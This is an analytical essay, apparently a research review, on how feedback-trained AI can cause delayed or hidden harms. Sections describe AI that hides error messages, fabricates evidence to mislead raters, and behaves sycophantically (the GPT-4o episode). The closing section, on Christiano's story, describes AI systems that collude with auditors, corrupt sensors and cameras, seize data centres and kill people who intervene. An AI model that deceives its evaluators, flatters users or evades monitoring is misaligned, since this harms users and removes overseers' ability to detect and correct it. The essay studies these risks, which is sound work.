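In the worst case, N steps of hindsight leave a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference unaccounted for, where γ is the discount factor per step. With one-year steps and a discount of 3% a year, seven years of hindsight leave 0.97^8, or 78%, unaccounted for. Reducing this to 10% would take about 75 years of hindsight. For the pipes, though, fifteen simulated years would probably be enough if the simulator modelled them accurately.

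The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose the bad plan saves the city $20 million over fifteen years but causes bursts that cost $60 million. An evaluator who sees the simulated accounts will reject the plan if the simulator predicts more than a third of the damage. The shopping results also suggest that a rough simulator can be enough, because the chatbot's own small model was nearly as useful a simulator as the large one.

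But the harm was hard to see because nobody had good data on how fast old joints weaken. A simulator trained on the same records might predict none of the extra bursts. The evaluator would then approve the plan with more confidence than before, because the next fifteen years went well in the simulation.

Liang and colleagues argue that the AI has no incentive to distort the simulator's mistakes, because those mistakes don't depend on what the AI tells the user. This is a good argument about a chatbot, whose words can't change a television's resolution. But a pipe plan determines which pipes crews reline, so training will tend to favour plans that the simulator overrates, just as training on a surrogate index would favour plans that the index overrates.

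Hindsight simulation is most useful for harms that a simulator can predict but an evaluator overlooks, or that the AI has persuaded the evaluator not to expect. It can reveal these harms years before they happen, but not harms that the simulator can't predict.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Evaluators can also misjudge what an AI system has already done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and can discard error messages. An evaluator compares the records of two failed installations, one with an error message and one without. If the evaluator assumes that no message means no problem, the second record gets the better rating, and the assistant learns through training to hide errors.

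In their model, s is the full sequence of events, G(s) is its true value, and O(s) is the part that the rater sees. The rater forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which is the probability that sequence s′ produced what they saw. The value that the rater sees in s is then

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

summed over the possible sequences s′. If the same events always look the same to the rater, then standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the system with the highest average G_obs. The true value G affects the choice only through what the rater believes.

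Suppose a failed installation is worth −1 if the user knows about it and −2 if the user doesn't, while leaving the computer untouched is worth 0. The rater sees no error message and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the computer was left untouched. The rater's score is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4. A failure with an error message scores −1, so the assistant gets a higher score for the hidden failure even though it is worse for the user.

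Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects a suboptimal system in this setting, the system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation means that the system appears to perform better than it does. Overjustification means that it gives up some real performance to make a good impression. A pipe planner would show overjustification if it relined sound pipes outside the town hall before failing ones elsewhere.

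A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaved, and reasoned perfectly, would not be fooled by a missing error message. Lang and colleagues also consider adapting the training algorithm to account for what the rater can't see. If developers know how the rater forms beliefs, they can sometimes recover the true values from the ratings. In other realistic cases, different sets of values fit the ratings equally well, and more ratings of the same kind don't show which set is correct.

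Delayed harm fits this model if we treat the years after the rating as part of the sequence that the rater can't see. Liang and colleagues stress that their focus is different because they study what people later do with the advice. In both cases, though, the score depends on a belief that the AI can influence.

### Persuading evaluators of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined whether ordinary RLHF makes models better at misleading real people. The models it studied are now far out of date, but the study became prominent evidence, and later criticism of it is instructive.

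Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In the first, Llama-2-7B read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model based on evaluations of similar arguments and another with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbots. In the second task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a program to solve a problem and received a reward if the program passed two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

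For each task, human evaluators then judged the answers that the models gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF. The 35 people who evaluated question answering were given the passage and had three minutes per question. The ten students who evaluated programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
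|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain why they accepted more wrong programs.

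The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. The software had cut the passages so short before training that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward models weren't given the passages and had no way to check whether an answer was right, but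 training could still reward arguments that sounded good.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using the newer Llama 3.1. They had the model reason before answering and gave the full passage to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

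In a partial replication, Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They found that the software also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but didn't test how much this affected the results. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check everything.

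The original study is therefore weak evidence about how often RLHF makes models misleading when evaluators have the information they need. It is better evidence about what happens when neither the model nor the reward can track the truth, which is close to what happens with illegible harm. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and point out that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. The shopping experiments avoid one of the original study's problems, because the chatbot had the product information and could have answered honestly, yet training on immediate feedback still taught it to make false claims.

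### When the score leaves something out

All these experiments used small models and limited training. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens in theory if an AI system keeps optimising a score that ignores some things people value.

In the model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Their utility is U(s), where s lists the levels of all the attributes. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. The AI system gradually changes the world to push a score towards its maximum. The score increases with each of J attributes, where J < L, and does not depend on the rest.

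One example is a service that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The score counts only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, in that order, and none can fall below 0. Utility is 16 and the score is 2. By shifting resources towards revenue and engagement, the system can bring all four levels to 5, which raises utility to 20 and the score to 10. It can then raise the score to 14.1 by bringing revenue and engagement to about 7.07 each and leaving nothing for diversity or well-being, but utility also ends up at 14.1, lower than at the start. Someone who checked only the early results would conclude that the score was working.

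Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the score is at its minimum. If one weren't, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase the score.

The paper's main theorem requires that, for every level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the score eventually brings utility down to u or lower, however low u is and whichever attributes the score includes. If the condition fails, the system can maximise at least one incomplete score without this guaranteed loss.

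Among all possible states with utility of at least u, compactness guarantees that one has the highest score. From that state, the system can reduce an omitted attribute and increase one that counts towards the score. The new state is possible and has a higher score, so its utility must be below u. A system that gets close enough to the maximum score must therefore also end up with utility below u.

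Several of these assumptions don't hold in real training. Not every omitted attribute competes with the score. Sound joints, for example, prevent some early bursts, so they raise even a short-term score somewhat. Training may also end while utility is still rising, because developers stop after a limited time and the correction term in RLHF can keep a model close to where it started. Some omitted attributes can't fall far enough to cause a disaster. The theorem is therefore a poor predictor of what any particular training run will do, but it does explain why good early results don't justify optimizing the same score further.

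Unlike the scores in the theorem, a human rating usually responds at least a little to everything the rater can see. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) credit a similar objection to Neth, who argued that researchers should also study simplified scores that omit nothing. Cross and colleagues find that such scores can fail badly too.

In Cross and colleagues' simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and people and an AI system each give every state a value between 0 and 1. Developers guarantee that the two valuations differ on no more than a fraction β of the states. The AI's valuation counts as catastrophic if optimising it without limit drives expected human value as low as possible. If people value some states more than others and consider none perfect, a catastrophic valuation can pass the developers' test whenever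 β allows even one disagreement.

One example is a railway junction with two trains. People value the four possible settings of the switches at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. An AI system agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. Its values are right for 75% of the settings, but a perfect optimiser of those values will always choose the crash.

This result shows that a catastrophic valuation could pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. The result also depends on very strong optimisation. Cross and colleagues mention quantilizers, systems that choose from a top fraction of the options instead of always taking the best. If one state in a million is wrongly valued as the best, a perfect optimiser will choose it every time, while a system that picks at random from the top 1% will choose it once in 10,000 times. Picking at random helps much less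 with the pipe plan, because the score overrates a whole family of plans that postpone relining, and these may fill much of the top 1%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the score as the world changes. They measure how much people care about attribute i in the current state by its sensitivity,

(∂U/∂s_i)/(∂C/∂s_i),

which is roughly the utility gained for each unit of resources spent on it. If the score rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity, and the system wastes no resources, small increases in the score also increase utility. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right things to reward at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and people should stop the system or change the score.

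People can adjust what they reward in time only if they can see the current level of every attribute and the system changes the world slowly enough for them to react. For example, a city that can't see how much its pipe joints have weakened has no reason to start rewarding relining until the pipes begin to burst.

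## Evidence from people who use AI assistants

Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants, and developers train on some of the ratings they give. If immediate ratings favour answers with hidden harms, the pattern should appear among these users. To test this properly, researchers have to record both whether people approved of an answer at the time and what harm it did later. Most studies so far have recorded approval well but later harm poorly.

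### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a well-documented case from a commercial product, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

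OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes in the update, including changes to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

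Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It had to weigh the good results against a few testers' unease, and it decided to release the model, which it later described as the wrong call.

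The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both used thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on such a test, whether or not its advice is good. The expert testers instead judged what the model was like to talk to.

OpenAI monitored the new model for two days after the rollout and decided by Sunday that its behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

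In this case, immediate approval favoured a model that OpenAI itself judged to be worse within days. The episode is weaker evidence about delayed harm, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures on what happened to people who took the model's advice. The flattery was also obvious within a weekend. A slight shift in advice that harmed people over several years would have passed the same tests and two days of monitoring.

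### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both approval and a possible harm in the same people. To see how common flattery is, they first took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was at fault. On average, the 11 AI models tested told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

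They then ran two randomised experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute from the forum, imagined that they were the person at fault, and then read either a flattering AI answer or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI model that the researchers had set up either to flatter or not to flatter. The researchers checked that the flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

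Participants answered most questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average for the flattering AI minus the average for the other AI.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---:|---:|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the AI's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. The effects barely changed when Cheng and colleagues adjusted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so they don't seem to be limited to especially gullible people. An exploratory analysis suggests that the effects arose partly because the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

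Because participants were randomly assigned to an AI, we can be fairly confident that the flattery caused these differences. We can't tell whether they lasted. Cheng and colleagues asked about willingness to make amends straight after the exchange, and did not follow up to see whether anyone apologised or lost a friend. A half-point difference on a seven-point scale might disappear by the next morning, or it might be enough to stop someone from making a difficult phone call.

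The second experiment is more realistic but harder to interpret. The researchers asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, and nobody outside the conflict judged who was at fault. Some participants may have been right to think they had nothing to apologise for, in which case their reluctance was not a harm. Both groups talked to an AI, so the results don't show how either version compares with a friend's advice or with no advice.

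### How people rate potentially harmful conversations

A larger study, led by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, examined conversations that people had for their own purposes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has severe potential for reality distortion if the AI confirms a delusion, and potential for action distortion if the AI writes someone's messages to a partner.

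The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. On a validation set, more than 95% of these ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

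To see what users thought, the researchers took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the baseline for the whole sample. The frequencies in the table are for the December conversations and come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Type of distortion | Frequency of severe potential | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where the harm seemed to have occurred |
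|---|---:|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above baseline | Below baseline |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

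The method partly guarantees the figures for value judgements and actions, which match what we would expect if people approve now and regret it later. The classifier looked for signs of harm in the conversation, and these often included expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who say they regret following the AI's advice will naturally give fewer thumbs-up ratings. The result does show that cases of later regret exist. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and said the words hadn't sounded like them.

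The figures for beliefs give stronger reason to doubt that later ratings will correct earlier ones. Some users adopted false beliefs that the AI had endorsed, and apparently acted on them, for instance by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of them kept believing, and approval remained above baseline. Hindsight feedback depends on people recognising a bad outcome. If the AI has changed how they interpret the outcome, they may still not see the harm after it has happened.

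Sharma and colleagues couldn't measure how often users came to regret advice they had approved of, because they saw each conversation in isolation. Someone who regretted the advice a month later and never mentioned it would look like a satisfied user. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of the December conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%, and they think both figures are probably lower bounds. Users who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Some may have wanted the assistant to decide for them and been content with that.

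Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would amplify the problem. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. They then used a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) to pick the best reply from larger and larger subsets. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, their share of the picks should have risen as the subsets grew, but it hardly changed.

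The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, did not reproduce the bias in users' clicks, although it didn't correct the behaviour either. This is important evidence against the simplest version of the worry. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is consistent with this finding, since the trouble there came when raw user ratings gained influence at the expense of a better signal. However, the classifier that judged the replies was noisy, and the artificial conversations did not represent normal use.

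Over the year covered by the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The models may have changed, people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with them, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, so sycophancy alone is less likely to explain the rise.

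### A four-week trial and its null result

Randomised trials lasting weeks give a less alarming picture. Fang and co-authors ran a four-week trial in which people talked with a ChatGPT model. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) says the trial measured self-reported loneliness and changes in how much participants socialised with other people. In the updated report of the trial, participants' assigned conditions had no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

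The null result comes from a stronger part of the design than the association with heavy use. The study randomly assigned people to conditions, so the groups should have been alike at the start apart from random differences, but it did not assign how much each person used the chatbot. Someone may talk to a chatbot more because they are lonely, and still be lonely four weeks later. A break-up in the second week could increase both chatbot use and loneliness without either affecting the other. As *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* points out, when someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be a cause, a response to the isolation, or both.

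Statistical adjustment solves only part of this problem. Researchers can compare heavy and light users who were equally lonely at the start, but that won't remove the effect of a break-up in week two. To learn what heavier use does, they could randomly limit some participants to ten minutes a day and leave the others unrestricted. They would then have to count people who ignored the limit as part of the limited group, because dropping them would again let participants' choices affect who is being compared.

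The trial found no significant effect, but it could have missed a small harm or benefit. All the participants used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without one. Even so, it counts against any claim that a few weeks of one kind of chatbot interaction rather than another will reliably make people lonelier. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained use, neither of which found any discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being. On this evidence, a few weeks of use does little harm or good to most people.

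These measures would miss loss of skill, which Mitchell and colleagues list among the long-term risks of relying on AI for work that people would otherwise have to think through. A satisfaction rating is unlikely to reveal the loss, because the assistant is still there to supply the answer. To measure it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to learn a task with or without AI help, then test everyone without it, preferably more than once. A lower score would not always indicate harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The loss matters more when people need the skill to notice that something is wrong, as an engineer does when checking an AI system's plan for a city's pipes.

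### Proposals for measuring later effects

Mitchell and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an assistant as an intervention and measure its effects on people over time. They ask for three things that hardly exist: validated measures of how people change as they use AI, records that follow the same people over long periods, and training methods that take the results into account. They give the example of a user who refers to depressive thoughts ten times. This may be curiosity about the subject if it happens within one conversation, but it may be a sign of serious risk if it is spread over ten weekly conversations. The amount of text is similar, and a test that covers one session at a time can't distinguish the two cases.

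Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining trials, studies of ordinary use and simulated users, because each has its own weakness. Trials can identify causes, but people drop out, and those who remain know their conversations are being recorded. Studies of ordinary use are more natural but can't separate the effect of the AI from everything else in a person's life. Simulated users put nobody at risk, but they become unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal kinds of harm that are missing from their training data.

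Independent researchers also need access to the data, most of which belongs to the companies. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run studies of how people use Claude, with the same privacy-preserving tool that its staff use. A programme like this could let outsiders investigate questions that a company has little reason to investigate. To measure delayed effects, though, researchers would also have to link each person's conversations over time and find out what happened to that person afterwards.

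None of these studies tests for harms that take years to appear. Cheng and colleagues stopped at the end of the session, Fang and colleagues stopped after four weeks, and the longest trial that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted twelve weeks. Extending a trial is difficult because participants drop out. If 5% of the remaining participants left each month, 54% would be left after a year and fewer than 1% after eight years. Those who stayed would probably be the people who got on best with the assistant.

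A more modest proposal is to ask people to rate the AI's advice again after they have acted on it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension for this called BITE. It asks for a first rating after a conversation about certain subjects, such as travel or shopping, then monitors the user's Gmail for a related message, such as a booking confirmation. When one arrives, BITE displays the original conversation and asks for a new rating. It also asks permission to share the browsing history between the two ratings, which otherwise stays on the user's computer.

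Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them both immediately and later, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. In one case, a participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, relying on ChatGPT's description. An immediate rating could not have reflected the mistake, because the participant learned only later, from one of those colleagues, that the policy had been repealed.

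The trial was a proof of concept, and its numbers are weak evidence. Of the five qualities in the researchers' table of changes, only trust changed significantly, with a p-value of 0.045. If nothing had really changed and the five tests were independent, there would still be a 23% chance of at least one result below 0.05. All 71 pairs of ratings came from the same eight people, and most of the captured conversations were about homework. Being asked again may also have made people more critical. One participant said the repeated questions made them notice how readily the AI agreed with them. A larger study could check for this by asking some users to rate a conversation again after the same delay, but before they had acted on it.

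Using the method more widely would require many people willing to let software monitor their email, and a way to include conversations with assistants on phones, which BITE missed. It would also require a better way to recognise outcomes. BITE matches an email to a conversation if they concern the same subject and more than half of the distinct words across the two appear in both. That may work for a hotel booking two days later. But if someone signs a bad lease on an assistant's advice and receives an unexpected repair bill three years later, the bill would share few words with the conversation, and the tenant might not remember having asked the assistant.

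*Position*, the 2026 paper on optimising language models for well-being, goes further and calls for developers to train on later outcomes. It proposes that they offer at least one opt-in mode judged by outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. Psychologists already have validated questionnaires for some of these outcomes, but developers would have to contact people long after their conversations and work out which replies contributed to the outcomes. Someone who has three conversations a day will have had about 540 after six months, and a questionnaire then gives one set of answers for all of them, whereas the same person could have clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on every one. If developers train on both kinds of feedback, the clicks will tend to dominate unless developers deliberately limit their influence.

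## How a more complex world limits what evaluators can judge

Asking people for a second rating helps only if they can work out what an AI system did and whether it turned out well. Both may get harder as AI systems take over more of the economy. Christiano's 2021 story describes a society where this happens over a few years, even though people respond sensibly to the problems they notice. The story is informal and proves nothing by itself, but each stage depends on a claim about what evaluators can check, and we can compare some of those claims with events since then.

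### From judging designs to judging results

At first, AI systems run factories, warehouses and building sites, write code, choose investments and help design new AI systems. People can still follow what is going on. An evaluator reviewing a factory design can ask what each robot is for, compare the design with a rival one, and reject it before construction starts. Developers can use those judgements as the training reward.

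Then the factories become too complicated for people to know exactly what the robots are doing. Evaluators can't say why one design is better than another, or whether it saves money by being fragile. Arguments for an investment come to depend on strange predictions about the next six months, such as what electricity will cost. People start judging results instead: whether customers like the products, whether the company pays its shareholders, and whether their cities survive in simulated wars. Evaluators can check these results well, but they can no longer reject a bad design before anyone uses it. If the damage comes after the design is scored, they miss the flaw, even if an engineer would have spotted it in a simpler factory.

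In his 2023 talk, Christiano said that the less people understand a field, or the less time they have to study each decision, the more reason they have to do what the AI suggests and judge it by the results. He compared this to a breeder selecting organisms by how well they do and ignoring how they make decisions.

In the story, people soon notice that some results are going wrong. An AI financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, which looks profitable until regulators shut it down. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city because the enemy also corrupts the city's communications, so everything seems fine from outside.

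When people discover a fraud, they penalise it and correct the false figures. The AI systems learn that a good early report is worth little if somebody exposes it as false a year later. This eliminates the crude frauds, and evaluators can still recognise a fraud when they find one. But the systems now aim to ensure that nobody finds anything wrong, and, as with any late penalty, they can do this by avoiding harm or by avoiding discovery.

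### Machines that watch machines

Next, people make deception harder. They audit the auditors, put cameras in the auditors' offices, and install so many sensors that many others will record anyone who tampers with one camera. This works for a while because evaluators know how a camera works and where it points. They no longer understand the factory, but they can still check its reports against evidence that the factory's AI doesn't control.

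In the story, the economy keeps getting more complicated. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Academics study AI-designed machines instead of designing their own, and chief executives get their talking points from AI assistants. When criminals start using untraceable drones, AI systems build and maintain a vast network of cameras and records that links each attack to someone responsible. People can see that the attacks have stopped, but they don't know how the network stops them or whether it would report its own failure. The sensors began as an independent check on AI systems, but AI systems now design, install and run them. One reader of the story asked how people would know that nobody was dying, since most of us already rely on news sources to tell us.

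After people lose control of the sensors, warnings also stop being useful to them. For a while, AI watchdogs can explain why a particular change is dangerous, and people act on what they learn. Later, nobody can tell a true alarm from a false one. Some AI auditors always find that everything is fine, while more sceptical ones always report a danger but can't demonstrate it in a way people can follow. Investigators who take a factory apart find huge numbers of components and can trace where each one came from, but can't tell what it is for.

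The problem with these warnings is one of probability. If W is a warning and H is the harm, then

odds of H after the warning = odds of H before × P(W | H) / P(W | no H).

An auditor that always reports a danger will do so whether or not the danger is real, so its warning leaves the odds of danger unchanged. An auditor that never reports one is just as useless. Evaluators could learn which auditors to trust by comparing past warnings with what happened later, but only for harms they eventually see.

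In the last stage, the systems for detecting problems fail without leaving a trace. The AI systems would have foreseen and prevented any disaster that was going to appear on camera, so the remaining danger is a disaster that also compromises the cameras. Machines exploit weaknesses in the sensors, disrupt communications, seize data centres and replace the training data with endless good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Any reports that evaluators can still read are excellent but unrelated to what is happening.

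Another reader objected that an AI system would have to be stupid to confuse a measurement with the thing measured. Christiano replied that the systems in his story understand the difference. They look for plans whose results people will judge to be good in hindsight, because training rewarded this, and corrupting the measurement eventually becomes such a plan. People can add more sensors, but choosing the right ones requires someone to anticipate a new kind of failure, and human thinking is slow compared with the automated economy.

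### How far Christiano believed it

In Christiano's story, alignment is harder, society more competent, and the outcome worse than he expected. He also assumed that the AI systems would keep trying to make things look good to people rather than acquire some unrelated goal in training. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these assumptions. The percentiles describe how far each assumption is from what he considered typical, so multiplying them would not give the probability of the story.

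The speed of change matters a great deal, because evaluators fall behind only if the world gets complicated faster than they can learn about it. Christiano guessed that going from a fairly strange world to one completely transformed by technology would take between 3 and 30 years. He set the story near the 3-year end, which felt a bit fast to him, and thought much slower change would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. Over thirty years, a new generation of engineers could grow up studying the automated factories, and some long-delayed harms would come to light while people could still respond.

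Christiano also doubted that any real society would be so well organised. A less competent one might have AI systems committing fraud everywhere at a much earlier stage, which would be unpleasant but would give people plenty of visible evidence that something was wrong. When a reader suggested using AI negotiators to broker an international agreement to stop until people understood the technology better, Christiano said he did not think this was infeasible.

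### Objections from readers

One reader asked why no inspecting AI exposes the plan to take over the cameras, when doing so could earn it a large reward. Christiano agreed that if an AI could demonstrate the danger in terms people understood, developers would train AI systems to do that. The plan in his story therefore can't look clearly bad to people, even after someone has pointed out every catch. It might depend on interactions between computer systems that nobody can work out, or on an experiment that would cost too much to run. It might also involve building new AI systems whose behaviour people know only from other AI systems' predictions.

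Christiano listed this among the ways the story is more pessimistic than his usual view. Many harmful plans would not meet the condition. With the city's water pipes, for example, an inspecting AI could add up thousands of postponed relinings and show the total to an engineer, who would understand the problem at once. The plan's assumption about how fast old joints weaken is closer to what he had in mind, because an AI might have good reasons to doubt it but no data that would convince anyone else.

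Another reader asked why safety researchers in the story don't use AI to improve alignment, for example by having AI advisers criticise one another's proposals. Christiano replied that they do, and that developers train the story's AI systems with methods like these or better ones. He assumed the methods don't change the outcome, which he considered a reasonable possibility. His reply shows the story is consistent but gives little reason to expect AI help to fail. One possible reason is that people who can't judge an AI-designed factory might also miss errors in safety research done by AI.

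Some readers doubted that the technology would become so hard to understand. One expected that somebody would still know how each layer of a complicated system worked, and that reports would show how well each design performed for its cost. Christiano answered that reports about outcomes were the kind of understanding that worried him, because they are a poor way to learn about risks to a whole system.

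The same reader suggested a failure closer to ordinary engineering. An AI that designs cars is more likely to leave something out than to hide a weapon in one, since a weapon's extra weight would only lower its score. If a car can pass every crash test without a certain piece of metal, the AI will remove it. People then die in crashes that the tests didn't cover, or the car wears out too soon. The reader noted that human designers make the same mistake, and hoped that engineers could add a test and have a new design ready within a week. That would work for a fault that shows up in the first few crashes, but it would come too late for a weld that fails after ten years.

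The car example, like the pipe plan, does not require a plot against the sensors, so it is more useful than the story's ending for thinking about delayed harm.

### Trust in specialists and trust in machines

Most people already live among things they don't understand. In his talk, Christiano said that if someone showed him an Amazon warehouse, he would have little idea what was going on and would trust that somebody had sensible reasons for it. He doesn't think this is inherently bad, even if only AI systems understand some things, and his optimistic scenarios include AI systems that keep other AI systems in check. But in the most important fields, there might be no person who knew what was going on, which would be new.

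A patient who can't judge a surgeon can rely on other surgeons who can. They trained in different places and work for different hospitals, and some would willingly report a rival's mistake. The patient's trust depends on other surgeons being able to discover poor work. If no human understands a field, a second opinion has to come from another AI system, which may have been trained on similar data and to maximize a similar score.

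The value of a second opinion depends on whether the two advisers make the same mistakes. Two advisers who each miss one problem in ten will both miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten if their mistakes are identical. Christiano's talk raises the same concern about AI systems that monitor each other. When one system misbehaves, the others can oppose it or alert people, but this protection disappears if all the most capable systems have the same fault.

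Human specialists can share a fault too. One reader of the 2021 story said it closely resembled the run-up to the financial crisis of 2007–2008 if he replaced "AI" with "complex financial product". In his account, even the analysts admitted they didn't fully understand the products, and nobody minded while the money kept coming in. AI systems have some advantages over human specialists, because people choose how to build them and can put the same system through thousands of test cases, far more than a surgeon would accept. These advantages justify trusting AI systems with work whose results testers can recognise as good or bad, but they don't help much with harms that nobody knows how to test for.

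### Too much to review, or too hard to understand

An evaluator can miss a harm because there is too much work to check, or because checking the work wouldn't reveal the harm. Suppose evaluators properly review a fraction c of an AI system's work and recognise each harmful item they review with probability p. They will then catch a fraction c × p of the harmful items. Hiring more reviewers can raise c to 1, but p will stay at zero if nobody knows what to look for.

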